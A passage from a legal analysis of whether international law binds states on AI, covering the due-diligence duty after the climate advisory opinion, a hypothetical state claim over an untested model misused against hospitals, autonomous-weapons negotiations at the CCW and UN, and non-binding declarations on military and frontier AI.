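China reacted differently. The day after the opinion, its foreign ministry spokesperson said that the opinion reflected the long-standing position of developing countries, including China (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2025*, Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025). He emphasised the role of the UN climate treaties and the responsibility of developed countries to take the lead, but did not mention the customary duty to prevent harm. China later co-sponsored an unsuccessful amendment to the resolution on finance for developing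 countries, then voted for the resolution, according to E&E News' *UN climate resolution passes despite US opposition*. The resolution refers to obligations "as identified by the Court", so by voting for it China accepted more than its spokesperson had. As with seabed mining, one leading AI state has supported a legal position that the other rejects.

Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) describes the resolution as an affirmation of what states believe international law requires (*opinio juris*). Governments' explanations of their votes make that harder to accept. Timor-Leste voted in favour but said its vote should not be treated as *opinio juris*. Australia supported the resolution without agreeing with every part of the opinion, and Britain's delegate took much the same position on the opinion,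 according to Young's *The UK's explanation of vote on the UN General Assembly resolution*. Russia said the vote and the objections ruled out any claim of *opinio juris*.

The vote on a Saudi amendment is better evidence of support. The amendment would have removed the statement that the Court had identified the obligations, and would have asked states only to consider the Court's views where appropriate. It lost by 97 votes to 34, with 26 abstentions, though some of the 97 opposed every amendment to protect the compromise.

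In the debate, Belize applied the exposure reading of "specially affected" on behalf of small island states, arguing that their views should carry particular legal weight on whether rising seas change maritime boundaries. It added that states that disagreed could rely on the persistent objector rule.

### Does the duty cover AI?

The principle in *Corfu Channel* applies beyond the environment, and the case itself concerned ships damaged by mines. *Handle with Care* (Coco and Dias, 2023) discusses due diligence obligations in the use of AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) goes further and argues that states must regulate AI because it might threaten human existence. The paper relies on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which it considers a general principle of international law.

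Neither precaution nor human rights law is a secure basis. The judges in the climate case used precaution only as a guide to how much care a state must take. Human rights treaties mainly protect people in a state's territory or under its control, so they offer less protection to victims abroad. China has also never ratified the covenant that protects the right to life. The duty to prevent harm to other states is a more promising basis.

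The strongest objection comes from the law on cyberattacks. In 2015 a UN group of experts that included Americans, Chinese and Russians agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts online, but listed this as a voluntary norm. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan consider due diligence a legal duty in cyberspace. The United States has said it has not found the practice and *opinio juris* to support such a duty, and Britain and Israel have also expressed doubts. China has said no state may knowingly let others use its territory for online activities that undermine another state's security or interests. China's wording is broad enough to cover a good deal of political speech, so it may be a poor basis for a shared rule.

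Those who accept the duty can argue, as the Court did about the climate, that a general rule covers new activities without new custom for each one. Sceptics can reply that the environmental duty developed through decades of declarations, treaties and judgments that cyberspace lacks. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities apply only to harm with physical consequences. A court would probably find some duty if an AI system contributed to deaths abroad and the host government had known of the danger. It would be much less likely to find one if the harm were lost jobs or false information.

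### Hospitals in another country

Suppose sixty governments endorse a code recommending that independent experts test every frontier model before release. The code is explicitly non-binding, as current AI declarations generally are. State A hosts a leading developer, refuses to endorse the code and has no testing law. The developer releases an untested model, and criminals use it to break into hospital networks in state B. Operating theatres close for two weeks and patients die.

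State B would first have to show that the duty applies. Its case is stronger if the model runs on servers in A, because the criminals are using A's territory throughout the attack. If they downloaded the model and ran it elsewhere, only the release took place in A, and B would have to argue that releasing it was a dangerous activity that A permitted on its territory, as Canada permitted the smelter.

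B would also have to show that A could foresee the harm. The climate opinion takes its definition of a duty to prevent from the 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, where the Court held that the duty arises when a state learns of a serious risk or should normally have learned of it. Published warnings from A's own security agencies would help B a great deal. A general worry that AI might be misused would probably not be enough. A cannot escape the duty by staying ignorant, though, because the judges in the climate case expected states to seek the information they need.

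The code would then help to show what a careful government does. Although A never endorsed it, B could cite it as evidence that governments knew of the risk and that a reasonable precaution existed, without claiming that A had breached it. The disclaimer would not prevent this, because a court can use a non-binding text as evidence. The code would carry most weight if it described particular tests that were cheap, available and required by other states that host developers. A code that merely called for AI to be safe would give the judges no standard for assessing A's conduct.

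State A could answer that international law let it choose its own method. In *Pulp Mills* the judges let each state decide what an environmental assessment should contain, so A could argue that company testing and strict liability laws protected other countries just as well. It could also argue that the burden of proof should not shift to it as it does to a state outside the climate treaties. Nearly every state has joined a climate treaty, and judges considering climate change could also rely on decades of agreed science. Nothing comparable exists for frontier models, so B would have to prove that A had been careless.

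A would probably not be responsible if the developer had secretly evaded tests that A required by law and enforced with reasonable vigilance. It would have little defence if it had no law, no inspections and no way for developers to report dangers.

Compensation would be harder to obtain. A state can be responsible without proof that it caused damage, but compensation requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury. B would have to show that testing would have revealed the danger, that A would then have stopped or changed the release, and that the criminals would not have succeeded with another model. A is not excused because others contributed to the harm, but a court will not presume causation. In the genocide case, the judges found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the killings at Srebrenica, but awarded no compensation because they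 could not be sure that Serbia could have averted them. B might similarly obtain a finding that A broke the law and had to start regulating its developers, without receiving compensation.

B's claim would be much stronger if A had learned of the attacks while they were under way and said nothing. A court would not need a code on model testing to decide that a government should have passed on a warning to hospitals. Albania was held responsible in 1949 because it failed to warn of a danger it knew about. After the Chernobyl accident, states concluded conventions on early notification and mutual assistance, according to a United Nations legal note.

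B would probably struggle to find a court, because neither leading AI state accepts the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction. Even without A's consent, B could ask the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion, but the opinion would not bind A, and the one on climate change took more than two years. Without a court, B could demand an apology and new rules, and it could respond to a breach with countermeasures, suspending some of its own obligations towards A in proportion to the injury. But a small country that relies on A's cloud services to run its hospitals might decide not to take countermeasures.

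## Autonomous weapons: a majority for a treaty and a few states against

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, longer than any other use of AI. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Most states now want negotiations, and about a hundred support a binding treaty or are open to one. The United States and Russia oppose a treaty, and the talks take place in a forum where either can stop them.

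### From a meeting of experts to a set of elements

The main forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the consensus body that the sponsors of the landmine ban left in 1996 to negotiate elsewhere. Its 128 parties held a first informal expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, a year after campaigners launched the coalition now called Stop Killer Robots. They set up a formal expert group in 2016 and adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019, including that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. Many states asked for treaty negotiations at the 2021 review conference, but Russia, the United States and others refused.

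In 2023 the parties agreed that the expert group would formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). This wording let states that wanted a treaty and states that wanted guidelines work on the same text. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The report describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator. It leaves out attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific target and the timing. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said in the final session that choosing a particular enemy formation can bring a weapon within this exception, but choosing a class of targets and letting the weapon pick among them does not. A drone that a pilot locks on to one tank would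 therefore not count as an autonomous weapon, but a drone sent to destroy any tank it finds in a valley would.

According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference papers, the elements call for responsible human command and suitable limits on target types and on the duration and area of an attack. They also call for people to be able to switch the weapon off where feasible, and for armies to guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too readily.

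The elements contain no new ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) had recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. It also wants to ban weapons whose behaviour their users cannot predict, an idea that had wide support but was dropped in the search for consensus.

### Regional declarations and the General Assembly

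Much of the early pressure for a treaty came from regions without a leading AI state. In February 2023 more than thirty Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Belén, Costa Rica, and called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) issued a similar declaration that September. In April 2024 the West African bloc ECOWAS did the same in a communiqué from Freetown, Sierra Leone. In all three texts, the governments called for a prohibition instead of declaring that one already existed.

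Late in 2023 Austria and other states took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on a resolution every year since:

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
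| 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The full Assembly confirmed the earlier resolutions with 152 votes in 2023 and 166 in 2024 (Podar, 2024, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*). In 2025 it voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, 2025, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*).

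Support held steady while the resolutions became more demanding. The 2023 text mainly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The next one arranged talks in New York open to all states, including those outside the CCW. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025). By October 2026 the committee was calling on them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

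However, an "instrument" need not be a treaty. The legal news site Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, so at least 65 of the 163 states that voted yes in October were not on the campaign's list. The vote is good evidence that governments want negotiations, but it does not show that 163 of them would accept a ban, much less that they think one already binds them.

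### China's five features

China abstained in October 2026, as it had in 2023, when CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* listed the votes by name. Its position differs from that of both the campaigners and the United States. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it did not extend this to developing them. In a 2022 working paper it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and described the unacceptable kind by five features:

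1. The weapon is lethal.
2. No human intervenes in it or controls it at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and can develop in ways that go beyond what people expected.

A weapon can be highly autonomous and still acceptable as long as people keep control of it, can suspend it at any time and can use it in line with the law of war.

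If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, almost no weapon qualifies. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop, and the law of war already forbids weapons that kill indiscriminately. The drone sent to hunt tanks in a valley would be acceptable if an operator could recall it. China can therefore support a binding ban without giving up any weapon its army is likely to want.

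China's definition could still be useful. The United States also accepts that indiscriminate weapons are illegal, so both leading AI states might recognise as law a rule against the weapons China calls unacceptable. That rule would be very modest, though, and the states that met in Belén and Freetown want much more.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what should follow the expert group's report. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol ready that year. A protocol is a treaty attached to the CCW, and it binds only the states that join it. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days a year, with a draft in 2028.

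On 4 November, the United States had proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratifications. It added that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal for a protocol was weakened. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal earlier in the week, but by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. During Friday night the majority gave up the word "protocol". At about two in the morning, the wording on the screen was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions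 and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both phrases had been removed and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that advocates stronger international law, and the conference's final document does not name the states that objected. But Jurist also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. On this account, Russia did most of the blocking on the last night, though the American paper suggests the United States would have resisted a commitment to a protocol if Russia had not.

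Under the new mandate, the expert group will meet for ten days a year in 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, then recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The recommendation requires consensus, so the same states can block it again. The mandate goes further than the 2023 one, which asked the group to write only the elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass was either half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

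### What armies already do

Weapons that can select targets on their own have existed for decades. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has carried since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without an operator's command, because a sailor would react too slowly. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at any enemy radar that switches on. Israel has sold it to several countries, including China. Few governments objected to either, probably because both weapons attack machines.

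Attacks on people are harder to document. In 2021 UN investigators reported that forces in Libya had attacked retreating fighters with Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which could strike without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer denied that the drones choose their own targets, and the investigators did not establish that any of them had killed someone autonomously.

Accounts also differ on how widely autonomous weapons are used in today's wars. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes a growing deployment of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. According to activists cited by ABC News, armies have used drones that strike independently only in select instances. The two accounts probably use different definitions. Many drones in Ukraine carry software that steers them over the last few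 hundred metres, when jamming cuts the pilot's signal. The pilot has usually chosen the target by then, so these drones would not count as autonomous weapons under the expert group's description.

Customary law on autonomous weapons is difficult to establish because state practice counts only if other states know of it, and from the outside a drone that picked its own target looks the same as one that a pilot guided. Public practice mostly favours the states that want freedom to use such weapons. A Pentagon directive of 2012, revised in 2023, required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and extra review for some systems, but it did not ban any. It is also hard to find a government that has accused another of breaking a ban on autonomous weapons as such. Governments instead protest about civilian deaths, under rules that apply to every weapon.

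Restraint is also weak evidence of a binding norm, since most states that refrain from using autonomous weapons do not have them. Belgium offers slightly better evidence, because its parliament asked the government in 2018 to ensure that Belgian forces never use them. But that was a political request, and its supporters were also asking for a new international ban.

### Does asking for a treaty concede that no rule exists?

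A government that urgently calls for a ban seems to admit that none exists yet. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It took the General Assembly's yearly requests for a convention against using them as a sign of what states wished to achieve, not as proof of existing law.

A call for a treaty does not always imply that no rule exists yet. In December 1946 the General Assembly affirmed that genocide was a crime under international law and, in the same resolution, asked for a draft convention on it. States may want a treaty to define an existing rule, or to add inspections and penalties. What their call implies depends on whether they also say that the conduct is already illegal.

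On autonomous weapons, the answer depends on the proposal. The Red Cross's case against unpredictable weapons rests partly on existing law, because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. A treaty ban on those weapons would largely spell out that duty. The Red Cross relies more on ethics when it asks for a ban on weapons that target people, since a machine might identify enemy soldiers accurately in a desert with no civilians in it. Anyone who claims that customary law already forbids weapons that target people has to explain why so many governments say they still have to negotiate the ban.

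### Objectors to a rule that nobody has declared

Russia has voted against all four First Committee resolutions on autonomous weapons and argues that the existing law of war is enough. The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and against the next two. This change in its votes does not rule it out as a persistent objector. None of the four resolutions declared that international law forbids autonomous weapons, so no vote on them accepted or rejected such a duty.

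The reasons governments give for opposing a treaty could later serve as legal objections. In a working paper of November 2026, the United States denied that anyone had shown a need for new legal limits, and the Biden administration also preferred a non-binding code. If a ban became customary international law in the 2030s, the United States could cite papers like these to show that it had objected early and openly.

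In September 2026, just before the expert group adopted its report, Turkey's delegate said that Turkey would join the consensus but did not acknowledge that the text reflected "settled rules of customary international law". Turkey reads words such as "must" in the text as only repeating duties that each state already has. The delegate also repeated Turkey's consistent view that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument, and asked for the statement to go into the record. The statement is a model of how a state can protect its position because it is clear, public and early, and it refers to customary law by name, which a vote against a resolution does not do on its own.

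For now, none of these states needs an exemption. If the specially affected states are those that develop or use autonomous weapons, they include the United States, China, Russia, Israel, Turkey, South Korea, India and Ukraine. At least four of the eight have opposed the resolutions or a binding instrument, and China has abstained. This would probably be enough to stop a wide ban from becoming custom. If countries where others fight with these weapons, such as Libya, also count as specially affected, the supporters might have a majority.

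The states opposing a treaty have had little to block so far, because its supporters have not claimed that a ban already exists. The supporters could change that with a General Assembly resolution declaring that existing law prohibits weapons whose effects their users cannot predict. The United States and Russia might find it awkward to vote against that, since both say that existing law is sufficient. If they agreed that existing law contains this prohibition, it would bind them.

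### The text that the objectors accepted

The September elements may be more useful against the United States and Russia than the October vote, because both countries joined the consensus on them. Every army must already distinguish civilians from soldiers, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions, and the elements, though not binding, suggest what that involves when a weapon selects its own targets. The International Court of Justice used non-binding standards similarly in its climate opinion, to assess the care that an existing duty required.

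Suppose a state releases a swarm of drones over a town with no time limit, and they kill people at a market two days later. A court could ask why the commander set no limits on area or duration, when the state's own delegates had agreed that such limits help armies obey the law. The state could reply, as Turkey did, that the text is only a technical reference. That is a reasonable argument against a duty to adopt any particular limit, but a weaker excuse for having adopted none.

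### What the Martens clause adds

Campaigners who think autonomous weapons are already unlawful often rely on the Martens clause, which the Russian diplomat and jurist Fyodor Martens proposed at the Hague peace conference of 1899. In its modern form, civilians and combatants in cases no treaty covers remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The preamble of the CCW repeats the clause, so the United States, China and Russia have all endorsed it.

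Lawyers read the clause in three ways, each giving it more force than the one before:

- It reminds states that a weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty bans it. Custom and the general rules on targeting still apply.
- It guides interpretation, so that a court faced with an unclear rule should prefer the more humane meaning.
- It is a source of law in its own right, and a weapon that offends humanity or the public conscience is therefore illegal.

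Only the last reading would ban autonomous weapons on its own. Human Rights Watch, a member of Stop Killer Robots, has argued that the weapons would fail both of the clause's tests because machines feel no compassion and much of the public finds the idea repugnant. Løvold reports an October 2026 survey, published by the Future of Life Institute, in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. The institute campaigns for such a treaty. Support for a treaty does not show that people think the weapons are already illegal, and a British survey is weak evidence of opinion in China or Russia.

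In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the Martens Clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but it found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons. Britain had argued in that case that the clause does not make a weapon illegal by itself and that opponents must point to a customary rule. Russia, whose delegate had originally proposed the clause, had argued that it was out of date because later treaties had supplied the complete code its drafters were waiting for.

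In its 2000 *Kupreškić* judgment, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave the Martens clause a larger role, holding that it allowed a sense of legal necessity to count for much more than practice in forming the law of war. On this basis, the tribunal concluded that custom forbids reprisals against civilians, which Britain did not accept. Applied to autonomous weapons, the argument would make the conduct of the leading military powers matter less. But it would still need many states to say that the law already forbids the weapons, and they have mostly said that it should.

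The clause therefore probably has a modest practical effect. It prevents a government from arguing that the treaties permit whatever they don't mention, and it gives judges a reason to read the duty of precaution strictly. It does not make a ban binding as customary law when both state practice and *opinio juris* are lacking.

### Staying in the CCW or leaving

Løvold concluded after the November conference that states serious about binding rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. They could invite willing governments to a separate conference, as Canada did for landmines. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter smaller bombs over a wide area, and a treaty followed in 2008. Alternatively, the General Assembly could convene negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the ban on nuclear weapons.

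The case for leaving the CCW rests largely on its record. Its parties adopted their last new protocol in 2003. Their annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. A state that wants no treaty has no reason to make concessions in 2028 that it refused in 2026, and the weapons will have spread by then. Sponsors elsewhere would also start with support, since by August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

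Japan's government argued the opposite in 2024, saying that rules on these weapons need the participation of states with advanced technology and that it preferred effective rules to legally binding ones. A treaty without those states would restrict Japan while leaving the arsenals of North Korea, Russia and China untouched. By leaving the CCW, the sponsors could also lose the benefit of American and Russian agreement to the September elements, which matters only as long as both governments keep working on the text. Both could treat a process outside the CCW as other states' project.

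The landmine treaty is also a less encouraging precedent than it seems, because the military value of antipersonnel mines was doubtful, whereas armies expect autonomy to matter more each year, particularly where jamming cuts the link to a pilot. Cluster munitions are a closer comparison because armies value them more than mines. The United States stayed out of the treaty banning them and sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the treaty in 2025. Autonomous weapons are also harder to stigmatise, because a software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous, and a photograph of the wreckage may not show whether it was.

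Still, the CCW's consensus rule makes a protocol unlikely, which weakens the case for staying. The sponsors could also use more than one forum. The CCW's landmine rules still bind the United States, even though it rejects a separate landmine treaty. Similarly, the expert group could keep clarifying existing law while other states negotiated bans on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people. The group meets for only ten days in 2027, which leaves time for separate talks.

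A separate treaty would do more if some producers of the weapons joined the negotiations, as Britain and France did for landmines. None of the seven states that proposed a protocol in November is among the main developers of autonomous weapons. Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2, has said it does not want a binding instrument.

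## Declarations on military and frontier AI: codes that say they do not bind

Governments are arguing about a treaty on autonomous weapons, but on other uses of AI they have mostly written declarations, which they can agree on within days because nobody intends them to create legal duties. The United States and China both signed the first large declaration on military AI in 2023, but neither signed the latest one in February 2026.

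### Three summits on military AI

The Dutch government began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. In the resulting 25-point Call to Action (REAIM, 2023), the endorsers said they would "work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions. Most of the other points are acknowledgements or invitations, such as one inviting states to write national strategies. The endorsers also recognised that adopting AI too late may put an army at a disadvantage. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), the listed states underline the need to put responsible use "higher on the political agenda", which a government could agree to without changing anything its army does.

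Reports differ on whether China signed the 2023 Call to Action at The Hague. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters story, leaves China out of the endorsers at both The Hague and Seoul. But a 2023 Reuters story, published in the South China Morning Post as *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, reported that both leading AI states had signed. Courthouse News reported the same from The Hague, and DW also counts China among the 2023 endorsers. China therefore signed in 2023 and dropped out at the next summit, in Seoul.

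| Summit | States present | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | about 80 | about 60 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 96 | 61 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 at the summit, 45 later | no | no |

The Seoul figures come from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*. Russia could not sign there because the organisers had not invited it. The Seoul text, the Blueprint for Action, contained the most specific promise of the series. Its endorsers pledged to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, as GZERO Media (2024) reported.

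The third text, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), gives more detail on military practice. Its endorsers recommend that operators train on a system before using it in operations, that armies keep audit trails, and that each defence ministry name an official responsible for military AI. The text does not repeat the nuclear pledge, and it mentions the Seoul text only as something to build on.

Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made governments hesitant to sign. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. Their discomfort suggests that such texts have consequences. Governments probably expected others to cite the document against them.

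The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists the 45 states that have since endorsed the text. They include Ukraine, Turkey, South Korea, Britain and France, all of which build or use military AI. So even on the narrow reading, the endorsers include several specially affected states. The sponsors of a rule on frontier models could not claim the same. But Israel, India, Russia and the two leading AI states are not on the list.

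### The American declaration of 2023

The United States announced its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the Hague summit and issued a final version that November. More than fifty states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. Under the declaration, senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses of AI, militaries should test their systems, and operators should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

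According to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in military*, South Korean officials said the Seoul text covered much of the same ground as the American declaration, but they wanted a discussion that no single state dominated. The main difference is that REAIM also seeks support from companies and universities, while only states endorse the American declaration. The first American draft, from February 2023, contained a pledge of human control over nuclear weapons. Washington left the pledge out of the final version, but it reappeared in Seoul.

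*International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) reports critics' complaints that neither the Hague text nor the American one defines "responsible" AI. The American text is still better evidence in one respect, because a leading AI state wrote it. If American forces used a system that nobody could switch off, other governments could point out that the United States had itself told armies to avoid this.

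American involvement has since declined. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, refer to the declaration's capacity-building work in the past tense and suggest that REAIM take over some of it. They also advise the middle powers that created REAIM not to worry about how much the United States and China participate. This advice is sensible for sharing training methods but less useful for making law, because state practice that leaves out the two leading AI states would probably not be representative.

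### Two texts on frontier models

The civilian declarations are more recent. In September 2026 the leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed a text that the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They called for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day, according to The Next Web's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

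On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six states signed it that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere, Mistral AI, Synthesia, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs. A day later the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but left out Sakana AI.

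The signatories made three main commitments:

- They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format.
- They accept responsibility according to their role. Developers will disclose what their models can do and the known risks, and will install ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
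- They will share information about serious incidents. Governments will also offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. CeSIA, a French safety group, said the text lacks teeth. It sets no shared limits on risk.

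Five of the six original signatories had signed the September call for mandatory tests, but they accepted weaker terms on testing seven weeks later. In Paris, developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. In return, the governments gained the companies' signatures and new partners, including France. Governments often make this trade, but it makes the later text weaker evidence of a duty to test.

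Unusually, the Paris text contains no statement that it is voluntary, and its signatories repeatedly "commit" to things. It probably could not bind them in the way that France's statements on nuclear tests bound France in 1974, because most of the commitments are too general for a court to apply. The promise to publish evaluation results is more specific, but a government still decides which findings are sensitive.

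### UNESCO, the UN dialogue and the American refusal

The most widely supported text is the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which the 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's culture and education agency, adopted by consensus in November 2021. China joined the consensus, although the text says that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. Few governments would take China's agreement as an admission that international law restricts its surveillance, partly because the members agreed to apply the text "on a voluntary basis". The United States was outside UNESCO at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

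In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to set up a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to civilian AI. They provide advice and discussion but cannot make rules. The United States still objected, and in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that it "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

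These statements might not exempt the United States from a customary rule on frontier models if one ever formed. To claim exemption as a persistent objector, the United States would have to deny that it had a duty under that rule. Kratsios rejected control by international bodies, and a state can oppose a UN regulator while accepting that it has a duty to test dangerous models itself. The statements are better evidence that states have not generally accepted such a rule. It would be hard to argue that states broadly regard AI safety standards as international law while a state that hosts many of the leading developers rejects even a UN role in discussing them.

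### Why a voluntary text is weak evidence

The clearest evidence of *opinio juris* is a government's public statement that the law requires a practice. Endorsing a voluntary text is usually evidence that the government does not think the law requires the practice. In A Coruña, the endorsers "invite" states to "consider" risk assessments and to build confidence with rivals "on a voluntary basis", among other steps. This wording would count against anyone who later cited the text to show that armies must carry out risk assessments.

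The soft verbs also remove a second kind of evidence of custom. This evidence appears when a state breaks a rule and others protest, or when the state makes excuses, as Iran's government did in early 1979. But a state that declines an invitation has broken no rule, so other states have nothing to protest and nobody has to take a position on what the law is.

A disclaimer, however, covers only the document itself, not every rule the document mentions. Parties to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must already review whether new weapons are lawful, and the A Coruña endorsers repeated that duty, citing existing obligations. They also affirmed that states and individuals, not machines, bear legal responsibility, which would make it awkward for an endorsing government to blame an algorithm for an unlawful attack.

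These passages add little because they repeat existing law. The new provisions, such as audit trails and training before operational use, are the ones the states were most careful to keep voluntary.

### How the missing conviction could develop

RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that a binding agreement on military AI may never come, and that managing the risks may depend on whether summits like REAIM can entrench norms. Those norms would be political at first, but they could become law if governments accepted them as legally binding, which the declarations do not do.

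For the recommendation that armies test AI systems thoroughly before use to become binding, governments would have to endorse it at successive summits, preferably in firmer words each time, and write it into their own laws or military manuals. They would also have to say that they test because international law requires it, for example because a commander with an untested system cannot know whether it distinguishes soldiers from civilians. Testing only to prevent expensive failures would not count as evidence of a legal obligation.

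Protest would be the hardest part. If another country's army used an untested system and killed civilians, governments would normally condemn the deaths. To support a rule on testing, they would also have to say that the failure to test itself broke international law. Small states can make that claim as well as large ones.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi distinguishes soft law that moves towards becoming binding from soft law that only accumulates, and so far the AI declarations look more like the second kind. Sweijs and Romansky counted at least seven international initiatives on governing military AI by September 2024. The REAIM texts have made some progress by becoming more detailed since 2023, but they have lost endorsers, including both leading AI states. The nuclear pledge appeared in the first American draft, disappeared from the final version, returned in Seoul and was missing again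 in A Coruña. On civilian AI, the wording changed in seven weeks from "mandatory" testing to testing "where appropriate".

More signatures would not necessarily help. Sweijs and Romansky describe "norm signalling", in which states endorse a norm for the sake of their reputation, or to get into a discussion, without changing what they do. If a state endorses five declarations and carries out none of them, each one adds to the evidence that it did not regard them as law. The sponsors would do better to pick one or two duties, repeat them in the same words and report on how each government carries them out.

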